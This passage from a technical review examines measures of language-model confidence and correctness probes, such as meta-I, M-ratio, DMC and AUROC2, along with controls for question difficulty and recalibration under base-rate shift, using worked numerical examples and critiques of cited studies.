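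The resulting M-ratios are both uninformative and misleading. Gemma is tied for the highest M-ratio, although its log-probabilities are the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mistral has the lowest M-ratio but the highest AUROC2. Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the models' M-ratios and their z-ROC slopes, as one would expect if the M-ratio reflected only unequal variances.

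Meta-d′ and type-2 d′ are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues list *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* among the studies that estimate meta-d′, but it uses type-2 d′.

### Bits of uncertainty removed

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. This measure, meta-I, can be calculated from just the counts of right and wrong answers at each confidence level, without assuming normal distributions.

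Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If a share p of answers is right, the entropy of correctness is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all or none are. Meta-I is the entropy before seeing the confidence level minus the average entropy after seeing it:

meta-I = H(a) − Σ_k (n_k / N) · H(a_k)

As in Murphy's decomposition, a is the base rate, n_k is the number of answers at level k, and a_k is the share of them that are right. Dividing by H(a) gives the proportion of the uncertainty that confidence removes:

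normalised meta-I = meta-I / H(a)

For the 1,000 answers in the running example, the entropy H(0.7) is 0.881 bits. Probe B splits them into a group of 600, of which 90% are right, and a group of 400, of which 40% are right. The entropies of these groups are 0.469 and 0.971 bits, and their weighted average is 0.670 bits. Probe B therefore reduces the entropy by 0.211 bits, and its normalised meta-I is 0.24. Probe A leaves all the answers in one group, so the entropy stays at 0.881 bits and both measures are 0.

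Normalised meta-I is low for most useful signals, so a value of 0.24 is not necessarily poor. It reaches 1 only if the answers at each confidence level are all right or all wrong. In Dayan's worked example, a person judged which way a striped patch was tilted and was right on 855 of 998 trials, including 415 of the 420 on which they were confident and 440 of the other 578. The confidence ratings removed 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer was right, or 16%.

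Meta-I is closely related to the resolution part of the Brier score, since both compare the groups' success rates with the base rate. Meta-I does this in bits and resolution in squared error. Probe B's resolution is 0.06 out of an uncertainty of 0.21, or 29%, which is similar to its meta-I as a share of entropy, 24%. Like resolution, meta-I does not measure calibration, so recalibrating Probe B would leave its meta-I at 0.211 bits.

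Meta-I also doesn't depend on which levels mean high confidence. A person who said "certain" when expecting to be wrong and "unsure" when expecting to be right would get the same value as someone who used the words normally. If Kale's probe with an AUROC2 of 0.33 reversed the ranking of the one with 0.67, both would have the same meta-I. But anyone who trusted the first probe's high scores would tend to accept the wrong answers. Researchers should therefore also report AUROC2, or at least check that success rates rise with the score.

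In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) writes that meta-I was developed for two-choice tasks and does not apply to tasks with more choices, although Cacioli cites the paper as evidence that meta-I suits tasks with many alternatives. Fitousi proposes a generalised version that uses the stimulus and the response instead of correctness. This version needs a fixed list of stimuli and responses, which open-ended questions don't have. Meta-I can still be calculated for open-ended answers whenever someone has graded them. It discards information about which wrong answer the model gave, but that matters little for deciding whether to trust an answer.

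### Small samples and the number of levels

Estimates of meta-I from small samples are too high on average. Even if confidence is unrelated to correctness, success rates will differ slightly between confidence levels by chance, and the formula counts these differences as information. With K levels and N answers, the average excess is roughly (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. With eight levels, this is 0.05 bits for 100 answers, nearly a quarter of the uncertainty Probe B removes, and 0.005 bits for 1,000 answers.

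Probes are especially prone to this bias because they usually give every answer a different score. If each score counted as a separate level, every level would contain a single answer and have an entropy of zero. Normalised meta-I would then be 1 even for random scores, so researchers have to group a probe's scores before calculating it.

A permutation test estimates the remaining excess. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the confidence levels among the answers, which breaks any real link with correctness, and recalculates meta-I each time. The average shuffled value estimates how much apparent information arises by chance, and subtracting it from the original value corrects the estimate. The share of shuffles that match or exceed the original value shows how often chance alone would produce a value that high. Cacioli sorted log-probabilities into eight levels and used 2,000 shuffles.

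More levels can also raise meta-I legitimately, because a finer scale can separate answers that a coarse one groups together. Dayan regards this as an advantage over the M-ratio. In data from 20 people who rated their confidence on a nearly continuous scale, meta-I kept rising, on average, up to ten levels. A probe with ten levels can therefore score higher than a stated confidence with three partly because its scale is finer. A researcher can accept that difference when comparing how useful the two signals are as delivered, but testing whether the probe would still be better on an equally coarse scale also requires grouping its scores into three levels.

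Meta-I also depends on the position of the cut-offs. In one of Dayan's simulations, moving the cut-offs between four levels raised meta-I from 0.10 to 0.12 bits without changing the underlying confidence. Choosing the cut-offs that maximise meta-I on the test answers would inflate the result, so researchers should set them on the training data.

### Entropy and difficulty

Dividing by H(a) corrects for the initial uncertainty, but not for how much of it the available evidence could have removed. Psychologists mean the second correction when they talk about correcting for task difficulty.

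For the ideal observer from the previous sections, normalised meta-I triples when d′ rises from 1 to 2, while the M-ratio stays at 1 because the observer uses all its evidence in both cases. With a d′ of 1, the observer is right 69% of the time, and its confidence removes 0.052 of the 0.89 bits of uncertainty about whether it is right, or 6%. With a d′ of 2, it is right 84% of the time, and its confidence removes 0.117 of 0.63 bits, or 19%.

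Dayan defines a second ratio that does make this correction. It divides meta-I by the meta-I of an ideal observer with the same d′, so both of these observers would score 1. But calculating it requires a d′, which open-ended questions don't provide.

Where both ratios are available, the one based on entropy may suit probes better. Dayan simulated an observer with a d′ of 1 who made decisions, and a rater who had a noisy copy of the observer's evidence plus private information about the stimulus. When the private information was weak, the rater removed 0.10 bits of uncertainty, which was twice as much as the ideal observer but only 12% of the total. When it was strong, the rater removed 0.62 bits, which was 12 times as much as the ideal observer and 70% of the total. Dayan argues that the decision-maker's performance is a poor standard for judging a rater who knows much more, and prefers the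 share of uncertainty removed in such cases. A probe trained on thousands of grades can also have much more information than the decision-maker.

Even normalising meta-I does not fully correct for the base rate. Suppose a probe gives its high score to 77.1% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, as Probe B does, but the model is right 95% of the time instead of 70%. AUROC2 is still 0.786. Meta-I falls from 0.211 to 0.050 bits, mostly because there is less uncertainty to remove, but the normalised value also falls, from 0.24 to 0.17.

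### Two versions of one study

Cacioli's study is the main application of meta-I to language models, and its history shows how much a result can depend on the measure and the grades. The four models answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli preregistered hypotheses for three of the models, stated in terms of the M-ratio, and added Gemma later.

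The second version, dated 15 July 2026, replaced the M-ratio with normalised meta-I. On the trivia questions at a temperature of 1, meta-I was 0.328 for Mistral, 0.292 for the base Llama, 0.276 for the instruction-trained Llama and 0.143 for Gemma. This order was nearly the reverse of the order by M-ratio and exactly the same as the order by AUROC2, so in this sample meta-I added no information about which model had the best signal. The four models were right on 43% to 60% of the questions, so the entropies of their accuracy lay between 0.971 and 0.995 bits, and dividing by them changed almost nothing.

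The results by subject changed just as much. Cacioli writes that the earlier finding about subjects still holds, but this is true only in that scores still differ between subjects. In the first version, Mistral's M-ratio was lowest on arts and literature (0.68) and highest on science and technology (1.07). In the second, its normalised meta-I was highest on arts and literature (0.337) and lowest on science and technology (0.286). Gemma's M-ratio had been highest on geography (1.51), but its meta-I was lowest there (0.065).

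*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) had already built on the first version. It cites that version's results by subject and describes a procedure for finding the subject where a model's confidence is least informative and training the model on that subject alone. A developer who followed this procedure using the M-ratios would have trained Mistral on arts and literature, where its confidence was already the most informative.

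In the second version, the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least informative. Cacioli was cautious about this result because only four models were tested and there is a simple explanation. A weak model makes many obvious mistakes, which tend to have low log-probabilities. A stronger model gets those questions right, so its remaining mistakes are mostly near-misses that are hard to detect. Normalised meta-I doesn't correct for difficulty, so it can't separate this effect from a real difference in the quality of the confidence signal. The order of the models also didn't fully replicate on Natural Questions, although the paper says it did. The values there were 0.243 for Mistral, 0.192 for the instruction-trained Llama, 0.140 for the base Llama and 0.108 for Gemma, so the two Llama models changed places.

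The grades are another reason for caution. The software accepted an answer if its text was at least 85% similar to a reference. This rule works badly for models that answer in sentences, because "The capital is Paris" is only 40% similar to "Paris" by that measure. This probably explains the bias against wordy models mentioned in the first section.

Grading errors can strongly affect meta-I. With the grader from the first section that missed 42% of correct answers, Probe B's normalised meta-I would drop from 0.24 to 0.06, even with the same answers and scores. A grader that misses more correct answers from one model than from another distorts both their accuracies and their meta-I, so its grades can't support a claim about how the two are related. The figures by subject are also less certain than they look, but grading can't explain the reversals between the two versions, because both used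 the same grades.

Cacioli also tested whether meta-I predicts how much a model would gain from abstaining when its confidence is low. Keeping only the half of each model's answers with the highest log-probabilities raised accuracy from 42.7% to 70.7% for Mistral, from 42.8% to 68.1% for the base Llama and from 60.0% to 77.4% for Gemma. The rank correlation between meta-I and the gain was 0.80 across the four models.

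Gemma's higher starting point explains only part of its smaller gain. A perfect signal would have put as many right answers as possible in the top half, raising accuracy by 42.7 points for Mistral and 40 for Gemma. The actual gain was about two-thirds of that maximum for Mistral and less than half for Gemma.

Still, the correlation is weaker evidence for meta-I than it looks, because meta-I and the gain come from the same answers and confidence scores. A signal that does well on one will usually do well on the other. AUROC2 ranked the models identically, so it predicted the gains equally well. With base rates this similar, a researcher could have used AUROC2 alone and avoided choosing levels or correcting for small samples.

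### Turning questions into pairs

Another approach is to give the model a two-way choice. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, DMC, for measuring confidence separately from skill at the task. It pairs the correct option of a multiple-choice question with each wrong one and presents each pair in both orders, so a question with four options becomes six two-way choices.

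To compute the DMC score, Liu and colleagues ask the model to pick an option and give its confidence, which they group into levels. They calculate d′ from the choices in the usual way, then fit a second value, d*, to the confidence levels, assuming that the model rates its confidence as well as its evidence allows. The fit minimises the squared differences between observed and predicted shares and requires accuracy to rise with confidence. The score is d*/d′. Liu and colleagues call it closely analogous to the M-ratio, and it seems to differ only in the fitting method.

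DMC avoids the problem with relabelling. Its d′ comes from the model's choices between options A and B, which don't depend on the confidence it reports, so the ratio isn't forced towards 1. Wang and colleagues report scores from 0.25 to 0.72 for three older models, LLaMA2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Their evidence that DMC separates the two abilities is much less convincing. They tested GPT-3.5 on eight datasets, from maths to business ethics, and compared how much each measure varied. The standard deviation of the DMC scores was less than 1% of their mean, compared with 29% to 73% for the area under the ROC curve. They conclude that DMC is unaffected by the task, but a measure that returned the same number for every dataset would do even better on this test, just as Probe A looks perfect on ECE.

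The DMC scores are too stable to be credible. With one way of asking for confidence, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight datasets. Even if its true efficiency were identical on all of them, chance should have produced a wider spread. Judging by the interval for GPT-5's M-ratio in the previous section, each dataset would need several hundred thousand pairs for scores to agree this closely. The scores may agree because the fit depends heavily on its starting values or restrictions and only weakly on the data.

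The figures for the area under the ROC curve are odd too. For four of the six ways of eliciting confidence, the standard deviation of the eight areas is larger than about 38% of their mean, which is the most it could be if all eight lay between 0.5 and 1. Either some areas were far below chance or the calculation differed from the one described.

Wang and colleagues also found that higher DMC scores were associated with better results on a task where models could decline to answer. They compared nine combinations of three models and three ways of eliciting confidence. GPT-4 had higher DMC scores than the weaker models but would probably do better on the task anyway, so the association doesn't show that DMC measures something separate from ability.

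Even a sound version of DMC would not measure open-ended answers. Choosing between two given options is easier than producing an answer, because a model may recognise a name it would not have recalled. The wrong option also comes from a test-writer, so, as with TruthfulQA, a signal that works well on ready-made answers could still miss many of the model's own mistakes.

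## Tracking single answers or the success rates of groups

A probe can be well calibrated and discriminate well without tracking individual answers. Probe C is the probe from the mixed-difficulty example in the section on meta-d′, with two topics of 500 questions replacing the easy and hard statements. The model gets 90% right in one topic and 50% in the other. Probe C scores every answer with the model's success rate on that topic, called the group base rate.

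Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC2 is 0.74, not far below Probe B's 0.786. Its Brier score of 0.17 is almost the same as Probe B's 0.1675. But within each topic its AUROC2 is only 0.5.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits AUROC2 into two parts:

AUROC2 = λ · AUROC2 within groups + (1 − λ) · AUROC2 between groups

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the running example, 85,000 of the 210,000 pairs have both answers from the same topic, so λ is 0.40. Probe C gives the two answers in each of these pairs the same score, and a tie counts as half. In the other 125,000 pairs, the right answer has the higher score 90% of the time, so the overall value is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74.

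The groups can also be single questions, with several attempts at each. In the standard design, researchers grade only one answer per question, so λ is zero and AUROC2 compares only answers to different questions. Even a high AUROC2 then can't show that the probe detected anything about an attempt other than the question it was answering.

Tracking single answers can mean two things. A probe may separate the questions in a topic that the model gets right from those it gets wrong, or it may separate successful and failed attempts at the same question. The distinction matters only when the model's answers to a question vary, as when it samples its answers and solves a problem on, say, six attempts out of ten. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question gives all ten attempts the same score, so it can't tell the successes from the failures.

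Six controls can help show whether a probe does more than Probe C:

| Control | Result for Probe C | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a classifier that reads only the text | No gain if the wording reveals the topic | The hidden state adds something this classifier can't get from the text |
| Compare with a baseline that knows how hard each question is | No gain | The probe has information beyond that measure of difficulty |
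| Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | AUROC2 of 0.5 | The score follows something that differs between attempts |
| Shuffle the labels within each topic | AUROC2 stays at 0.74 | If AUROC2 falls, the score is related to correctness within topics |
| Regress out surface features | AUROC2 of 0.5 if the features identify the topic, up to 0.74 if not | Those features don't explain the whole result |
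| Train the probe on another model's hidden states | The same 0.74 if the other model's states reveal the topic | The model's own states hold information that the other model's lack |

### What the question gives away

A text-only classifier matched the probes of Ghosh and colleagues in half of the usable cells. Whether it does so elsewhere depends heavily on the model and the questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with four baselines. One used word frequencies, and another used simple numerical features of the text. The third added the subject of the question, and the fourth also added a label for its expected difficulty (well known, obscure, or too recent for the model to have learned).

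On 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these baselines, which is within the variation between test folds. On samples from two public trivia sets, in which half the answers were right, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points. Most of that lead remained when Kazei left out the questions the model had refused to answer. Kazei chose the best of 29 layers, which favors the probe slightly but can't explain a lead of 20 points.

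In a study that first appeared in July 2026, Kirin used synthetic logic puzzles to probe a "looped" model, which passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe read the hidden states up to the 48th token of the model's reasoning, and Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. On 412 such answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC2 of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token log-probability.

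The probe beat a word-frequency classifier that read the same text and scored 0.641. But DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to judge the text, beat the probe with a score of 0.770. That lead depended on how Kirin graded the responses. When Kirin graded each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. On a second set of puzzles, also graded by the first answer, the probe and DeBERTa did about equally well.

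A probe that clearly outperforms a text classifier shows that a simple probe can extract the information from the hidden states more easily than that particular classifier can extract it from the text. It doesn't prove that the text lacks the information, because the model computes its hidden states from the text, and a good enough classifier could in principle recover whatever they contain.

A difficulty baseline tests whether hidden states help predict success beyond what is known about the problem's difficulty. On Kirin's second set of 1,164 puzzles, which had longer proofs, adding the hidden states to token log-probabilities raised AUROC2 by 0.153. Kirin then added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, including the length of the proof and the number of rules. This baseline scored 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states alone (0.683). Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053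 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Much of the predictive information in the hidden states was therefore also available from a description of the puzzle.

Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is right. The test took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems and used the results of the other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each solution was right. 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This predictor had an AUROC2 of 0.873 without using the text of the problem or the solution. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 answers each from Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.917. The probe studies that Bulut reviews report values from 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty alone could produce most of that range.

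Bulut also ran a new test on two small reasoning models, with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline used the problem's rated difficulty, its topic and simple counts from its text. Adding 15 signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, raised AUROC2 from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167. The test set had only 17 problems, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit and is much weaker evidence than Bulut's work with public data.

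### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing attempts at the same question holds its difficulty fixed without having to measure it. Bulut applied this control to a reconstruction of a probe that Joey David described in 2025. The data were 128 competition maths problems, each with 256 solutions from the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probe used hidden states from the first four tokens of each solution.

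The probe had an AUROC2 of 0.849 over a pooled sample of eight solutions per problem, close to the 0.84 in David's paper. Bulut then applied the same probe separately to each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions. The average AUROC2 within these problems was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to the 512th token. Scoring each solution by its problem's success rate on other attempts gave 0.981 on the pooled sample, so the probe was a fairly crude measure of problem difficulty and apparently measured nothing else.

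The pooled result also fell as the model wrote, reaching about 0.55 by the 32nd token. If the probe had been detecting whether the attempt was going well, it should have improved as the reasoning progressed. Bulut suggests that the early hidden states still carry information about the problem, and that later tokens gradually displace it.

A probe trained on pooled data might miss differences between attempts at the same problem because learning them does little to improve its fit. Bulut therefore trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state. It was at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. Almost all of the signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. On two of them, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

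Kirin's results are more favorable to probes, but only on one task. The table shows how often the probe gave the right answer a higher score than a wrong answer to the same question:

| Model and task | Pairs | Right answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, logic puzzles held out from training | 73 | 74% | 64% to 83% |
| Main model, all logic puzzles in the second set | 237 | 71% | 65% to 77% |
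| Related model, same puzzles | 102 | 57% | 46% to 67% |
| Main model, grade-school maths | 253 | 53% | 45% to 61% |

Difficulty can't explain the main model's result on logic puzzles, because token log-probabilities and facts about the puzzle identified the right answer in only 52% of the 73 held-out pairs. The other two results are compatible with chance, but their intervals also include a modest effect.

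It is less clear what the probe detected on the logic puzzles, but it was probably picking up signs of a hasty answer that were visible in the text. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model took longer to commit to the right answer than to the wrong one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of these pairs but in only 52% of the rest. A word-frequency classifier did as well as the probe on the held-out pairs, with 75% accuracy. Bulut's short failed solutions also seem rushed, so both studies may have found that rushed attempts are easy to recognize while other failures are not.

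Bulut predicts that these controls would also substantially reduce the AUROC2 values that Zhang and colleagues reported for reasoning models. This is a fair challenge, but the outcome is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues probed hidden states just after the model reached a candidate answer, and a worked solution contains much more to judge than its first four tokens.

### Shuffled labels and surface features

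Many datasets have only one answer per question, so researchers can't compare attempts at the same question, but they can shuffle the right and wrong labels within each topic. This preserves each topic's success rate but breaks any link between an answer's score and whether that answer was right. Probe C's AUROC2 would stay at 0.74. If Probe B's answers came from two topics with a 70% success rate each, shuffling would lower its AUROC2 from 0.786 to about 0.5. Researchers can repeat the shuffle many times to see how often chance alone would match the original value.

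Shuffling labels across the whole dataset can't replace this test, because it also removes the differences between topics' success rates. Probe C would fall to 0.5 and seem to have passed. Shuffling this way can still expose other flaws. Kirin trained probes on shuffled labels to pick the best of several candidate answers. They succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, when chance should have given 28%, and Kirin couldn't find out why. A probe trained on the real labels should therefore have to beat one trained on shuffled labels, not just the theoretical chance rate.

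How strict a shuffle within topics is depends on how the questions are grouped. If a topic called "history" mixes famous battles with obscure treaties, a probe that distinguishes the treaties from the battles will pass even if it tracks only the subtopic. Smaller groups make the test stricter but leave fewer right–wrong pairs in each.

Regressing out surface features also works with one answer per question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied it to 444 programming tasks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 40% of them on its first attempt, and a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted which ones with an AUROC2 of 0.881.

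Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone scored 0.657. Di Cicco therefore fitted a straight line to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe scored 0.842. Prompt length explains little of the result, but difficulty could still explain most of it. The benchmark grades its tasks as easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco did not compare the probe with those grades. Probe C would pass this test with no drop in score if the questions on its two topics were similar in length.

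Subhnil and colleagues controlled for more variables, using 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They regressed five variables out of the probe's log-odds: reasoning length, the problem's rated difficulty, its source, answer length, and whether the answer was a number. AUROC2 fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger one. The five variables therefore account for about a quarter of the probe's advantage over chance.

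The remaining 0.73 does not measure how well the probe follows single answers. Some of it may come from differences between problems that the five variables don't capture. The regression may also have removed useful evidence, since a model can write at length because it is stuck. Most problems had four solutions, so the same data could be used to compare right and wrong attempts at a problem directly.

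A further analysis suggests that this probe's scores reflected more than how hard each problem was. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from many points in its wrong solutions to see whether it could still reach the right answer. They counted how often the probe had scored a wrong solution at 0.5 or higher. For the larger model, it did so in 80% of cases where the problem seemed beyond the model from the start, and in 81% where one step had made the solution unrecoverable. It did so in only 47% of cases where the model could still have recovered at every point tested.

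A probe that used only each problem's success rate should have been best at flagging the problems that no restart solved, but this probe missed most of them. The restarts were limited to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the original budget, so some of these problems may have been solvable with the full budget. The probe's ECE was at most about 0.02 for each model, but a low overall ECE can hide a high rate of missed errors when wrong solutions are a minority of the data, as they were here.

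### Another model's hidden states

The remaining control tests whether the information a probe uses is specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), a probe predicts whether a target model's answer is right from the hidden states that a source model computes for the same question. The paper treats a hidden state as having two parts. The public part describes the question, such as its subject, and any model that reads the question could represent it. The private part reflects the source model's own processing, such as whether it recalled a fact.

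If a probe works better on the target's own hidden states than on another model's, the difference is evidence of private information. The comparison is fair only if both models represent questions about equally well. If the other model is much stronger, it could represent difficulty better and so hide the target's private information. If it is much weaker, ordinary information about the question could look private.

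Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, used this control on models that answer questions about images. They cite *Masked by Consensus* as finding that much of the information about correctness in hidden states is shared between models. Their probes predicted success rates for groups of questions rather than single answers. The groups were 31 kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and 109 image conditions, such as a given resolution or level of blur.

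Some groups are hard for every model, so Kim and Moon removed the part of each model's accuracy that the other models' average accuracy could predict. They did the same to the probe's predictions, then correlated the two sets of residuals. If the probe's predictions reflected only how hard each group is for models in general, this correlation would be zero.

They probed three models before the models attempted any of the questions. For kinds of task, the correlations were −0.38, −0.24 and 0.22, showing no sign of useful model-specific information. For image conditions, only the probe for GLM-4.6V-Flash had a correlation clearly above zero, at 0.44. But probes on the other two models' hidden states predicted GLM's particular weaknesses nearly as well, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.33. The average advantage of using GLM's own hidden states was 0.09, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.28.

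This is a good reason to be careful with the word "self-knowledge", but it is weak evidence that the models have none. The probes had only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions to learn from. Information particular to a model also appeared once it began answering. For each of 26 open models, Kim and Moon averaged the probability the model assigned to its own answers on five questions of each kind. This average had a mean correlation of 0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, compared with −0.01 for other models' probabilities on the same questions.

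### Accuracy or consistency

A probe can also use private information without detecting mistakes. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested them on topics left out of training. They fitted a linear probe while adjusting the model's weights, so their results may not fully apply to probes on unaltered models.

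For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favored:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 95% to one wrong option out of four and splits the rest evenly. Its accuracy is about 0.02, but its consistency is 0.82.

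Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. Training raised this to 0.73, but what the models learned depended on the subject. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with actual accuracy. Predicted accuracy was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

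Yax and colleagues found the same pattern across models. Predictions were closer to actual accuracy for questions similar to the training data and closer to consistency for less similar ones. They interpret the first result as the model learning its own record on familiar kinds of question, as an outside observer could, and the second as the model reading an internal state. Learning a record for each kind of question is essentially what Probe C does, though with much finer groups.

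A score that tracks how consistently a model gives the same answer would do better than Probe C on several of the controls, because consistency varies between questions in the same topic and may not be available from another model's hidden states. But the score would also be high for a misconception that the model repeats every time. Passing those controls is therefore evidence that a probe responds to something about the model and the particular question, not that it responds to whether the answer is right.

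### When knowing the difficulty is enough

One reply is that it is useful to know which questions a model tends to fail. This is a fact about the model, and a user who wants to avoid wrong answers may not care whether a low score reflects the question or the attempt. Bulut accepts that a program could use such scores to route hard questions to a stronger model. Bulut also reports Lugoloobi and colleagues' conclusion that hidden states encode difficulty specific to the model, which is a modest form of self-knowledge.

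Probe C supports this reply. Someone who checks 400 of the 1,000 answers would find 120 mistakes on average by choosing at random, 200 by choosing from Probe C's low-scoring topic, and 240 by using Probe B. Knowing the success rates of groups is also enough to estimate how many answers in a mixed batch are wrong, or to decide before the model starts which questions to give more computing time.

For some of these purposes, the accuracy of other models, where available, may be more useful than a probe because it reflects difficulty that models share. Kim and Moon scored how well different predictions ordered 11 kinds of task for handing over to a stronger system, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the ideal one. The models' stated predictions averaged 0.02, while the average accuracy of other models scored 0.84. The probabilities that the models gave to their answers did reflect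 their particular weaknesses, but scored only 0.22.

A probe that tracks only difficulty can't distinguish between options of equal difficulty. Using Probe C to choose among ten answers to one question would be no better than choosing at random, and a program couldn't use it to decide when to abandon a failing attempt and start again. Probe C also doesn't help a user who asks about only one topic. In the topic where the model is right 90% of the time, it gives all 500 answers a score of 0.90, including the 50 wrong ones.

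## What a change of subject, language or wording does

Researchers usually test a probe on questions from the collection they trained it on. Users ask about other subjects, in other languages and in their own words, and the probe's scores can then fail in two ways. If only the model's accuracy has changed, the probabilities are off, but the probe still ranks answers as well as before, and adding one constant to the log-odds of every score corrects the probabilities. If the relation between hidden states and correctness has changed, the probe ranks answers less well, and no remapping of the scores can fix that.

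### When only the base rate changes

Bayes' rule shows why one constant is enough. For an answer with score s,

P(right | s) / P(wrong | s) = [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] · [a / (1 − a)]

where a is the base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) defines prior shift as a change in how common each class is, while the observations within each class keep their distribution. Here the classes are right and wrong answers. Under prior shift the first factor stays the same, so if the scores were calibrated before, the correct new scores follow from

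new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[a′ / (1 − a′)] − ln[a / (1 − a)]

where a′ is the new base rate.

The recalibrated Probe B gives each answer a score of 0.90 or 0.40. If the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 40% on 1,000 new questions, and the probe still gives the higher score to 77.1% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then 309 right answers and 120 wrong ones will score 0.90.

| Score | Share right before | Share right now | Answers with that score now | Corrected score |
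|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 72% | 429 | 0.72 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 16% | 571 | 0.16 |

ECE rises from 0 to about 0.21 (0.43 × 0.18 + 0.57 × 0.24), while AUROC2 stays at 0.786. Adding the constant ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.7/0.3) = −1.25 to the log-odds of each score divides its odds by 3.5. The higher score's odds fall from 9 to 1 to 2.57 to 1, a probability of 0.72, and the lower score becomes 0.16, so ECE returns to zero.

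Base rates can change by much more than this. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting made-up content, 93% of the sampled answers to scientific questions contained such content, compared with 2.5% of those to common-sense questions.

The correction needs the new base rate, which nobody knows before grading some answers. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 for estimating it without grading. The method starts with the old base rate, corrects the scores, takes their average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. For Probe B the estimate goes from 0.70 to 0.61 to 0.55 and eventually to 0.40. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the method assumes a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate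 classifier. With Probe A the estimate would stay at 0.70, because Probe A's scores always average 0.70.

A fall in accuracy alone does not justify the correction. Suppose Probe C, which scores each answer with its topic's success rate, is applied to 125 answers from the easy topic and 875 from the hard one. Overall accuracy drops to 55%, but the scores of 0.90 and 0.50 still match the success rates of their topics. Correcting for the fall from 70% to 55% would change them to about 0.82 and 0.34 and raise ECE from 0 to 0.15.

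A probe's average score can fall along with accuracy when the questions get harder. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* moved a probe from trivia questions, of which Qwen3-14B got 73% right, to SimpleQA, a much harder factual set on which it got 7% right. ECE rose only from 0.015 to 0.075, so the average score must have fallen to 0.14 or lower without any correction, presumably because the hidden states reflected how hard the questions were.

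A safer method is to keep the old log-odds and use graded answers from the new setting to fit only the constant added to them. Medical statisticians do this when they move a risk model to a new hospital, and *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* calls it "recalibration in the large". For Probe C, the fitted constant would correctly be close to zero.

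### When the relation to correctness changes

Now suppose that on the new questions Probe B gives its high score to 43% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones. AUROC2 is then 0.5, and the best remapping gives every answer the base rate, which turns Probe B into Probe A. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) split the expected squared error much as Murphy did, but they count separately the information about correctness that is missing from the score, which no remapping can recover.

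Ungraded answers aren't enough to detect this failure. Probe B gives its high score to 43% of all answers here, as it did after the pure change in base rate, so Saerens and colleagues' method would again estimate the model's accuracy at 40%. If the true accuracy were still 70%, adjusting the scores to that estimate would raise ECE from 0.26 to 0.32.

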